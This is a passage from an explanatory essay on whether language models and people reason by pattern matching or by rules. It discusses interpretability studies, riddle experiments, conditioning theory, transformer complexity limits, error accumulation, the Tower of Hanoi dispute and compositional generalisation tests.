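Here D is how much more strongly the model favours the right answer than the wrong one, and D′ is its value after the replacement. Suppose D is 3. If replacing a head's output with its output from the "south of" version makes D′ 1, Δ is 2. If using its output from a version with a mountain instead of a painting makes D′ 2.9, Δ is only 0.1. That head responds mainly to the relation, while a head with the opposite results responds mainly to content.

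Next they switched off each kind of head, a few at a time. Without the content-sensitive heads, the model's answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off the heads that responded to relations had a smaller effect, smaller even than switching off random heads. The same was true on average over 15 models.

This is good evidence that content-sensitive heads help make these models resemble people, but their role may be smaller than it suggests. These heads tend to be in earlier layers, so switching them off also disturbs everything that later layers do with their output. Switching them off also lowered accuracy more, on average across the 15 models. Part of the lost resemblance could therefore be due to damage to the model.

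Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people also rely heavily on pattern matching when they reason about everyday events. This is a much bigger step, because nobody switched off anything in a person. Language models learn from text people wrote, so they would learn to imitate human mistakes whatever caused them. If people had an excellent world model but often used it hastily, their writing would contain mistakes, and a network might reproduce these by matching patterns. Models and people making the same mistakes is therefore weak evidence that they use the same method.

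The strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, were right 90 and 87 percent of the time, well above the human average, but their answers were less like people's. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that these models are still matching patterns, but have learned through further training to use abstractions better suited to the task. They couldn't check this because they had no access to the models' internals. DeepSeek-R1 writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and it wrote more on the problems that people found hard. This could mean that those problems need more steps, and that people tend to stop too early.

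### Riddles with the trick removed

If people and language models match patterns in the same way, they should fail on the same problems. *The Riddle Riddle* reports a case where they don't. The researchers altered 30 riddles so that they no longer needed a trick. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night, and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, the day after he arrived.

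Nine models answered each riddle ten times, and 100 people each answered three real riddles and three altered ones. The models were right on 84.9 percent of the real riddles and 50.7 percent of the altered ones, while people were right on 50.5 percent of the real riddles and 80.5 percent of the altered ones. Most of the models' mistakes on altered riddles came from treating them as trick questions when they weren't.

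Recall, the simplest kind of pattern matching, explains much of this. The researchers gave the models the first 40 percent of each real riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The models that did best reproduced 43 percent of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

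Both people and the models adjusted their approach to the riddle, and people adjusted more. People looked for a trick in 63 percent of the real riddles and 12 percent of the altered ones, a difference of 51 points. The models did so in 83 percent and 50 percent, a difference of 33 points. The human result is still less impressive than it looks, because a person who took every question literally would do well on the altered riddles and badly on the real ones.

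However, the comparison was unequal, because people had as much time as they wanted while no model used extended reasoning, the setting in which it works through a long chain of thought before answering. The experiment therefore compared something like a model's first response with a person's considered one. Even without extended reasoning, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 91 percent of the altered riddles, more than people did, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 30 percent. Both are large language models of the same general kind, so the failure can't be an unavoidable result of how such models work.

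The people also had little chance to make the same mistake, because few of them knew the original riddles, and the researchers excluded eight answers from people who did. People who do know the original can make the same mistake. In 1981, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered two, although they knew that the ark was Noah's. A fairer test would give altered riddles to people who had heard the originals many times, and would not limit the models' reasoning time.

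### Beliefs in conditioning

In *The Propositional Nature of Human Associative Learning* (2009), Chris Mitchell, Jan De Houwer and Peter Lovibond argued that even human conditioning depends on beliefs. On their view, a person sweats when a light comes on because she believes the light means a shock is coming, and no separate mechanism links the two automatically. This challenges defenders of association more than the earlier experiments on reasoning do. They already expect some logic in reasoning, but conditioning should be easier for them to explain, because Pavlov's experiments with dogs supplied the original model of an association.

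Much of their evidence comes from an effect called blocking. Suppose a light always comes before a shock. Once an animal has learned this, a tone begins to accompany the light, and the same shock follows. The animal learns little about the tone, although the tone and the shock occur together every time. The best-known associative theory, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, explains this with the following rule:

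ΔV = α(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the link from one cue to the shock, and ΔV is the change in that strength. ΣV is the combined strength of the links from all the cues present, λ is the greatest strength the shock can support, and α sets the speed of learning. If λ is 1 and the light's link has already reached 1, the part in brackets is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0 when the tone first appears with the light, so the tone's link stays at zero. An animal learns only when something surprises it, and the light already predicts the shock.

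A person could reach the same conclusion by reasoning. If the light alone brings a shock, and the light and tone together bring the same shock, then the tone adds nothing. But this only follows if two causes together would give a stronger shock. If every shock has the same strength, the tone might also be a cause, but its effect wouldn't show. So if people are reasoning, blocking should depend on whether they believe the effects add together.

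In 2002, Mitchell and Lovibond measured how much people sweated in response to cues for an electric shock. They found clear blocking only when they had led people to expect a stronger shock from two effective cues together than from one. The Rescorla–Wagner rule doesn't include people's beliefs about whether shocks add up, so by itself it doesn't predict this difference.

One main reply from associative theorists is that they can explain some of these results without beliefs. In related experiments, researchers taught the assumption through examples rather than instructions, and blocking changed in rats as well as in people. Mark Haselgrove showed in 2010 that an associative model could reproduce the rat results if the earlier and later cues shared some features, so that learning about one carried over to the other. This explanation works well when the assumption is taught through examples,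 but it is much harder to apply to a spoken instruction.

The other reply is that responses and beliefs sometimes move in opposite directions. In Pierre Perruchet's 1985 experiment, a puff of air to the eye followed a tone half the time, at random. After several puffs in a row, people expected the next tone to come without one, but they became more likely to blink at it. If blinking depended on what they expected, they should have become less likely to blink. Defenders of the belief theory have suggested that recent puffs may make the eye more reactive, whatever the person has learned about the tone. This is possible, but Perruchet's result is still the best evidence that people form some links without believing them.

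A reasonable conclusion is that people have both kinds of learning, and that beliefs matter much more in conditioning than Pavlov's model suggests. That makes it difficult to treat conditioning as the simple foundation of all other thinking, but it doesn't show that beliefs depend on symbols. A language model also changes its answers when it reads a new instruction, without any change to its weights.

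### Good models and too little time

Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker actually does with it. Someone who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Many psychologists explain mistakes in reasoning in the same way. In their view, people have abstract models of the world but too little time and memory to use them fully on every problem. Thomas Griffiths, one of the researchers behind *The Riddle Riddle*, has developed theories of this kind with Falk Lieder. According to these theories, a shortcut can be rational when the exact answer isn't worth the time and effort needed to work it out.

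Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, offers some support for the idea that everyday reasoning is pattern matching. In 2005, Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes gave people only ten seconds for each syllogism, and their answers depended more on belief and less on logic. The following year, Wim De Neys asked people to remember a pattern of dots while they reasoned. This made them worse at syllogisms where logic and belief disagreed, but not at the others. If people had only been comparing conclusions with their beliefs, neither the time limit nor the memory task should have mattered much.

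Good reasoning doesn't always need extra time. In 2017, Bago and De Neys asked people to answer immediately while remembering a pattern, then let them reconsider. Most people who ended with the logical answer had given it the first time. This fits a hypothesis Thompson et al. (2018) tested, that people who reason well may differ from others in their intuitions as well as in how carefully they think. Such intuitions could come from practice, as they do in chess.

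Reaction times are less helpful. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that people were slower and less accurate when logic and belief conflicted. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* attributes such delays to the time it takes to resolve disagreement between two processes that run at the same time, one logical and one based on belief. But a single network that settles on the best fit among many constraints would also take longer when the constraints conflict.

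Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can represent abstract models, but claim that ordinary reasoning relies little on them. They point out that a person who gets the compass problem wrong can reflect and see the mistake, and that people often need diagrams or pen and paper for tasks that require abstraction. So even if extra time removed every error, this would not refute their claim, because people might use the time to switch to a method they had learned at school.

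A better test would be to see how much correcting people on one kind of problem helps them with others. Researchers could explain why a painting that is north of Ali stays north when he turns around, and later give people quick problems about vases, dogs, lakes and cities that need exactly the same steps. If people have one model but had been using it carelessly, the explanation should help about equally with all the problems. If they match patterns, it should help most with vases, which resemble paintings, and least with lakes. The researchers could also give people something to remember while they answer. On the limited-resources reading, this should make all the problems harder by about the same amount, because they all need the same steps. If the less familiar problems became harder than the others, that would suggest that people didn't have a single model to begin with.

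An earlier finding by Lupyan, from 2013, suggests that people use pattern matching in one narrow case, judging whether a number is even. People who can state the rule for even numbers are slower to recognize 798 as even than some other even numbers, and sometimes call it odd, presumably because two of its digits are odd. Haste could explain these mistakes, but it wouldn't explain why many people who correctly call 798 even also say it is less even than 400, since the rule allows no degrees of evenness.

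## What pattern matching can compute when it is repeated

A person can tell whether 798 is even by looking only at the last digit and recalling that 8 is even, and this also works for a number with a thousand digits. Most problems can't be solved by looking at just one part, but a person can often solve them by recalling one small fact, writing down the result, and using that result to recall the next fact.

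### Adding with a table of 200 entries

To add ten-digit numbers purely by recall, a person would have to memorize a sum for every pair. There are 10¹⁰ such numbers, counting those with leading zeros, so there are 10²⁰ pairs. A computer that stored a billion sums a second would need more than 3,000 years to store them all, and they would still not cover eleven-digit numbers.

The method children learn at school needs far less. Each column contains two digits, and the carry from the previous column is either 0 or 1, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. For each case, a table can give the digit to write and the carry to pass on. This is how it adds 4,785 and 2,647:

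| Column | Digits | Carry in | Write | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 5 and 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens | 8 and 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 7 and 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4 and 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |

The answer is 7,432. Each row requires only recalling a stored item, the simplest kind of pattern matching, and the person can add numbers of any length with the same 200 entries. This works because the person writes down the carry. Without it, they could not tell whether 8 and 4 should give a 2 or a 3.

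In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works in much the same way. It has a tape divided into squares, and it is always in one of a limited number of states. At each step it reads the symbol in front of it and looks up that symbol and its current state in a table. The table entry determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Such a machine can add two numbers if each square holds a pair of digits and the machine has one state for each possible carry, 0 or 1. Its table needs 2 × 100 = 200 entries, plus a couple for when the digits run out. As far as anyone knows, machines of this kind can carry out any step-by-step procedure, given enough tape and time.

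Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used a similar idea to model human thinking in *Human Problem Solving* (1972). Their models consist of production rules, each with a condition and an action. When the contents of a short-term memory match a rule's condition, the action changes those contents, which may then match another rule. For example, if the digits to be added are 5 and 7 and there is no carry, a rule might write 2 and carry 1. Rules can also contain variables, as in Prolog. Newell and Simon were leading defenders of symbolic processing, yet each step in their models matches a pattern and changes the contents of memory.

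So relying only on pattern matching doesn't limit what a system can compute, as long as the system has memory, can repeat the matching, and matches exactly enough. Defenders of symbolic processing could fairly reply that they always meant exact matching of discrete symbols. The remaining disagreement is about whether a system can learn the right steps and carry them out reliably. A child gets the addition table from a teacher, and an engineer builds it into a calculator, but a neural network has to learn from examples and may end up adding in a quite different way.

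### What a transformer can do in one pass

A transformer sends the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer does the matching for all the tokens at the same time. A longer text therefore requires more matching within each layer, but the number of successive rounds stays the same.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a circuit built from threshold gates can do whatever a transformer does in one pass. A threshold gate switches on when at least (or at most) a certain number of its inputs are on. The circuit may get wider as the text gets longer, but the number of layers of gates between input and output stays the same. Computer scientists call the class of problems that these circuits can solve TC⁰.

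Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ leaves out many problems that ordinary computers solve easily. If so, no transformer can solve every system of linear equations, or every planning problem of a standard kind, in a single pass. A simpler example is a shell game in which someone hides a ball under one of five cups, swaps pairs of cups many times, and asks where the ball is. If another widely believed conjecture is true, no transformer can answer correctly in a single pass for every list of swaps, however long.

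Addition is within reach, although people do it one column at a time. A column receives a carry if some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on. A system can check this for all the columns at once. So some problems that people solve step by step can be solved in parallel.

The proof assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have limited precision, which grows by a fixed number of bits each time the text doubles in length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to precision far beyond anything practical. More importantly, the result concerns only exact answers on sufficiently long inputs. A transformer might handle 20 swaps perfectly but fail on some lists of 20,000.

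Merrill and Sabharwal suggested, more speculatively, that any network with the same degree of parallelism will have a similar limit. Parallel processing makes it practical to train these networks on enormous amounts of text, so a design without the limit might be harder to scale.

### What writing the steps down adds

A language model can work through a problem over many passes before it answers. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that models solved many more arithmetic and reasoning problems when they first wrote out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Each token the model writes becomes part of the text it reads on the next pass, so it can use earlier steps the way a person adding on paper uses a carried digit. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought by default.

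How much this adds depends on the number of steps. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal measured the steps against n, the number of tokens in the problem. If the steps grow only with the logarithm of n, which for a 1,000-token problem might mean about ten, they add little. If they grow in proportion to n, a transformer can play the shell game by writing down the ball's position after every swap. With about n² steps, it can find out whether a network of one-way streets contains a route from one place to another. If the steps can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve under the same kind of limit.

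The proof shows how a transformer could imitate a Turing machine by writing one token to record each of the machine's steps. To read a square of the tape, the transformer uses attention to find the token for the machine's last write there. This is recall by likeness again, set up so that only the right token matches.

To get this result, Merrill and Sabharwal assumed an idealized form of attention that divides its weight equally among certain tokens and gives the rest exactly zero. The softmax in real transformers always leaves a little weight on irrelevant tokens, as it did on "ball" in the example about the hungry dog. They also made small changes to the standard transformer design. Their proof shows that suitable connection weights exist, but not that training would find them. A solution may also need too many steps to be practical, since n² is a million for a problem of 1,000 tokens.

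Writing out intermediate steps still makes a large practical difference. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a simple task that required many steps in a single reply. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, completed more than 100, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432, and OpenAI's GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

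### How errors build up

Having enough steps doesn't help if one of them is wrong. If a system gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them, its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is pᵗ. At 99 percent accuracy per step, that chance is about 37 percent for 100 steps and about 0.004 percent for 1,000. LeCun used a similar argument in 2023 to claim that systems that produce text one token at a time are bound to stray from correct answers.

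The same formula can support optimism. The number of steps a system can complete with a 50 percent chance of success is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

This gives about 69 steps when p is 0.99, 693 when it is 0.999, and 6,931 when it is 0.9999. Improving single-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent lets the system complete tasks ten times as long, though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that tests of short tasks can make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't.

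They also tested the assumption that the error rate stays the same. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, so it needed no plan and no outside knowledge. Without a chain of thought, the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, almost never got the first turn wrong but had less than a 50 percent chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake.

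The models also became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes they inserted, the worse the models did on turn 100. Language models learn to continue a text as it began, and a text that begins with many errors is likely to contain more. Larger models had this problem too, but reasoning models did not.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant, independent error rate fits the data badly. On their account, the small weights that attention gives to irrelevant tokens add up as the text gets longer, but do no harm until their combined effect is large enough to change which token the model chooses. Their formula has two adjustable numbers. If one of them, the number of directions in which an error can push the answer, is 2, the formula becomes

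accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

Here c is the length of the task and r is a noise rate. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is about 98 percent at length 50, 63 percent at 100 and 22 percent at 200. A constant error rate that also gave 63 percent at length 100 would give 80 percent at 50 and 40 percent at 200. So when small errors build up steadily, a system can be nearly perfect for a while before its accuracy falls quite suddenly.

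The formula fitted the results well in almost all the tests, which covered eight tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts. It failed completely for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The researchers suspected the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they told it exactly which procedure to follow, the formula fitted again.

Raju and Netrapalli think models do perfectly on short tasks because they have to choose a definite token at each step. If the internal calculation puts a carry at 0.97, the model still writes "1", and the small error disappears. This partly supports defenders of symbols, since the reliability comes from writing discrete tokens, though no one had to add a separate symbolic component.

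In practice, long tasks may not follow such a smooth curve. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, treats the independence of errors as a useful starting assumption rather than a confirmed law. It concludes that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In 2025 a study from Apple started a public argument about whether reasoning models really reason. One of its tests was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

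In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They gradually made each puzzle larger and used a program to check every move. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon fell to almost zero. Near that point, the models also started to write shorter chains of thought, although they were far from their length limit. When the researchers gave the models a correct procedure and asked them only to follow it, the models failed at about the same size.

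In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Errors that build up with length would not explain this result. The researchers suggested that the larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples.

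*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, made three main objections. One was that the study counted models as failing River Crossing puzzles that had no solution. The puzzle can't be solved with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the unsolvable puzzles, but pointed out that the models had already failed with three pairs.

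Another objection was that models ran out of tokens or chose to stop. One model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." But at about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough to solve the puzzle with up to 12 disks, and Lawsen acknowledged in a corrected version that most models failed well before that point. Stopping early also doesn't explain wrong moves. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came after about 40 of the 255 required moves.

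Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and that using a tool to get an answer doesn't show understanding. That reply is reasonable if the question is how the models think, but it matters less for human-level AI, which is judged by results. An engineer with a long, repetitive calculation would also write a program.

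*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the two most disputed tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Tower of Hanoi, the model still struggled at around eight disks when asked for only a few moves at a time, so the length of the output could not be the problem. On River Crossing, it did much better than the earlier models. It had little trouble with a two-person boat, and with a boat for four it reliably moved 100 pairs across. It struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The length of the solution alone therefore doesn't determine how hard a puzzle is for a model.

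Giving the models a correct procedure didn't help, which may be the most revealing result. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a deeper weakness in following logical steps. Sinha and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite. They argued that lack of a plan can't be what makes the models fail, because they fail just as often when they have one. Raju and Netrapalli tested this more directly by relabelling the disks at random, so that a memorized solution would be useless, and supplying a simple rule for finding each move. Accuracy still fell steeply as the number of moves grew, and their formula for accumulated noise described the fall well.

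For the Tower of Hanoi, the evidence suggests that the models failed because they made errors in carrying out the steps, rather than because they lacked a method. The failure still matters, because a system that often loses track of its steps can't be trusted with long work. But the Apple study compared the models only with each other, and few people could recite 255 correct moves without looking at the disks.

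### Newer models and a million moves

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80 percent of the puzzles overall. On the Tower of Hanoi, all six models solved the two easiest levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. Average accuracy across the nine puzzles fell most sharply between the third and fourth levels. Stronger models have appeared since, so these thresholds are probably out of date. Some failures may also be due to the strict answer format, since four of the six models failed even the easiest Sudoku.

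Utsho and colleagues argue that real step-by-step reasoning should get worse gradually as puzzles get harder, and that a sudden collapse is a sign of shallow pattern matching. This doesn't follow for the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A system that followed the right procedure with 99.9 percent accuracy per move would solve about 88 percent of puzzles with seven disks, 36 percent with ten and 2 percent with twelve. Their better evidence is that success on one kind of puzzle often didn't carry over to another, which would be surprising if the models had a general method.

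Accuracy on individual steps is also a poor guide to whether a network has learned a procedure well enough to solve a whole problem. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports an experiment with Mamba, a network that uses a running memory instead of attention. The researchers trained it on puzzles with up to eight disks and tested it on puzzles with twelve. It got at least 99.75 percent of tokens right every time, but how often it solved the whole puzzle varied between training runs.

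Making models larger improves the individual steps, but *LEAD* (2026) argues that this alone doesn't stop errors from building up, and that long tasks need to be split into parts. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, into single moves, so that no call to the model had to deal with a long history. Several calls voted on each move, and the system finished without a mistake.

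Voting reduces errors because independent mistakes rarely coincide. If each vote is right 99 percent of the time, a majority of three is wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time, which raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37 percent to 97 percent. With nine votes, the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves would be nearly 99 percent. But if the model misunderstands a step in the same way every time, voting won't correct the mistake. The researchers also divided the task into steps themselves. The Tower of Hanoi divides neatly into moves, but in much ordinary work the difficult part is deciding what the steps are.

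## Whether trained networks learn rules or collections of shortcuts

A network that correctly answers "226 − 68 =" may have learned a general procedure for subtraction, or many narrow associations that together happen to favour 158. Both can do equally well on familiar problems, but a general procedure also works on unfamiliar ones, as the 200-entry addition table works for numbers of any length. Researchers can find out which a network has learned by giving it unusual problems or looking at what happens inside it.

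### Looking inside a network

The least invasive method is to record a network's activations while it works on many problems, then train a simple program, called a probe, to predict something from them, such as the answer. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not be using it.

To find out whether part of a network affects its answer, researchers have to change what that part does, as Studdiford and Lupyan did when they switched off attention heads or replaced their outputs. For example, researchers can take a network working on 226 − 68 and replace one part's activations with those it had when working on 21 + 17. If the answer 38 becomes more likely, that part carries information the answer depends on.

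### Adding without carrying

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used these methods on four older language models, mainly an 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position in the text. Individual units in the second half of the network's layers then produce the answer. For each operation, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to account for most of the model's performance.

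Most of these units respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active on subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range a more likely answer. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. No unit can subtract by itself, but together they can single out an answer. For 226 − 68, the unit for 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. If another unit favoured results ending in 8, that would leave 158, 168 and 178, and one that favoured results between 140 and 160 would leave only 158. (This is a simplification. Only the first unit comes from the study, and real units make answers more or less likely instead of ruling them out.)

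When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the units that responded to one kind of pattern, accuracy on problems with that pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and fell less on other problems. They concluded that the models relied on a "bag of heuristics" rather than on memorized answers or a learned algorithm.

With enough overlapping patterns, this mechanism could give the right answer to every problem in a limited range, because a number's approximate size and last digit together identify it exactly. Unlike the school method, it would not extend to larger numbers. Llama 3 also represents each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has no separate digits to line up in columns. The researchers acknowledge that a model that processes one digit at a time might work differently.

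In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates the size of the sum. The other finds the last digit from the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. An estimate that the sum is between 88 and 97 is then close enough to give the answer without carrying, because 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

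This method is hard to classify as either a rule or a shortcut. The fact about last digits is exact and applies to any two numbers with those endings, while the other route only produces an estimate. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method, including carrying the 1. It had presumably learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, and learned to add in a different way.

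Networks can learn a genuine algorithm for addition, at least when they learn nothing else. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that they had trained to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7. It memorized its training examples first, and only much later began to get new problems right. By then it was treating numbers as angles on a circle and combining them with formulas from trigonometry, such as

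cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

This method works for every pair of numbers on the clock, including pairs the network has never seen.

### How people add

People also mix recalled facts with procedures. In 1996 Jo-Anne LeFevre, Greg Sadesky and Jeffrey Bisanz asked adults how they had solved single-digit additions. The adults said they recalled the answer about 70 percent of the time. Otherwise they counted or changed the problem into an easier one, such as turning 9 + 6 into 10 + 5. The percentage is uncertain because it relies on self-reports.

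Other experiments found that people use shortcuts much like the ones in language models. Lester Krueger and Elizabeth Hallford showed in 1984 that people reject a wrong sum faster if it is odd when it should be even, or the reverse, as in 2 + 2 = 5. In 1991 Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a man with brain damage who could no longer tell that 2 + 2 = 5 was wrong but readily rejected 2 + 2 = 9. He seemed to have kept a rough sense of size but lost the exact facts. This suggests that people, like Claude, have separate routes for approximate and exact answers.

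The studies of language models looked at answers produced immediately, without written steps. The bag of heuristics shows that a model can add without the column method taught in school. People can too, since they also rely on recall and estimates when they answer immediately, and use the column method mainly on paper. A model's chain of thought would therefore be a fairer comparison with the column method.

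### Predicting orbits without a law of gravitation

Physics offers a clearer test, because one short law explains many different orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict a planet's next position from its past ones almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen.

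To find out whether the network had learned why planets move as they do, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. A system that already used this law should need very few examples. But when the network was given the true force at 1 percent of the points in our own solar system, its predictions for the other points were poor.

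The researchers then repeated the test on thousands of simulated solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. They ran the search on five samples and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When they gave a simple program the true positions, velocities and masses, the same search found Newton's law every time.

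A planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the orbit alone doesn't reveal the size of the force on it. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by showing the network two true forces from each test orbit, which left only the effect of distance to work out. However, predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing the forces. Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. A network that continued ellipses would have learned a general rule about orbits, though not one that gives the force.

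In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure partly to how the network received positions. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. Each token started with a random list of numbers, so the network had to learn from examples that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501. It learned only a rough map, in which a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, it could not calculate a force that depends on distance.

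Liu and colleagues fed the coordinates in directly and added noise to the positions during training, so that small errors in the network's predictions would be less likely to build up. They report that the network then learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of the forces. Over a short interval, a planet moves roughly like this:

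next position = current position + (current position − previous position) + effect of gravity

A network given a long stretch of an orbit can predict the next positions by continuing the curve. If it is given only the last few positions, it has much less of the curve to go on, and it predicts better if it calculates the effect of gravity.

So the original failure does not show that transformers can't learn a physical law. But the researchers knew which law they wanted the network to find, and chose the training conditions accordingly. Their assumptions were very general, for example that the near future depends on the recent past, but someone studying an unknown system might not know which assumptions to make.

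A network can also learn part of a world model. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe could recover the board from the network's activations, and when the researchers altered this internal board, the predicted moves changed to match. Vafa and colleagues found that their own networks had learned incomplete boards. When they trained one to report the whole board, it got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its board often matched those on the real one. The network seemed to have learned just enough about the board to predict legal moves.

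This partial knowledge still helped with other tasks. After further training, a transformer that had learned from Othello games was 96 percent accurate at judging which player had more pieces, compared with 75 percent for one that had not. A network may therefore learn something useful for new tasks without learning everything they require.

### From "jump" to "jump twice"

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about systematicity into a test called SCAN. Networks learned to translate commands such as "walk twice" into actions such as "WALK WALK", and got more than 99 percent right on randomly selected test commands. Lake and Baroni then taught them "jump" only by itself and tested them on commands such as "jump twice". The best network got about 1 percent right, although it had learned what "twice" did to other verbs.

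Five years later, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) nearly eliminated this failure by changing the training. The network was an ordinary transformer with no added symbolic component. For a comparison with people, Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 tasks, each with its own small invented language. In each task, the network saw a few examples of the language and had to interpret new instructions. Because the same word meant different things in different languages, the network had to work out its meaning from the examples instead of relying on one stored in its connection weights.

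The researchers then gave the network and 25 people a new language with seven words. In one version, "dax" meant a red circle and "lug" a blue one. Adding "fep" repeated a circle three times, so "dax fep" meant three red circles. "Kiki" swapped what came before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" meant a blue circle, then a red one. After 14 examples, people interpreted 80.7 percent of new instructions exactly right, and the network 82.4 percent. Both sometimes treated a word like "fep" as if it stood for another circle.

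The similarity is weaker evidence because the network's training included human-like mistakes at about the rate people made them. A version trained only on correct answers predicted people's responses less well. The better evidence is that a network from one training run got every new instruction right when it gave its single most likely answer, although it had never trained on that language. With similar training on SCAN, transformers got only 0.22 percent of the "jump" commands wrong, compared with 99 percent after ordinary training.

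But the method failed completely on SCAN commands that required longer sequences of actions than any in training. It also failed on more complex sentence structures in another test. Lake and Baroni concluded that this training works when a new task resembles the training tasks, even if the specific instructions are new. In 2025 Tim Woydt and colleagues argued that such networks succeed, if at all, only within a very narrow setup, and that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge therefore remains unmet.

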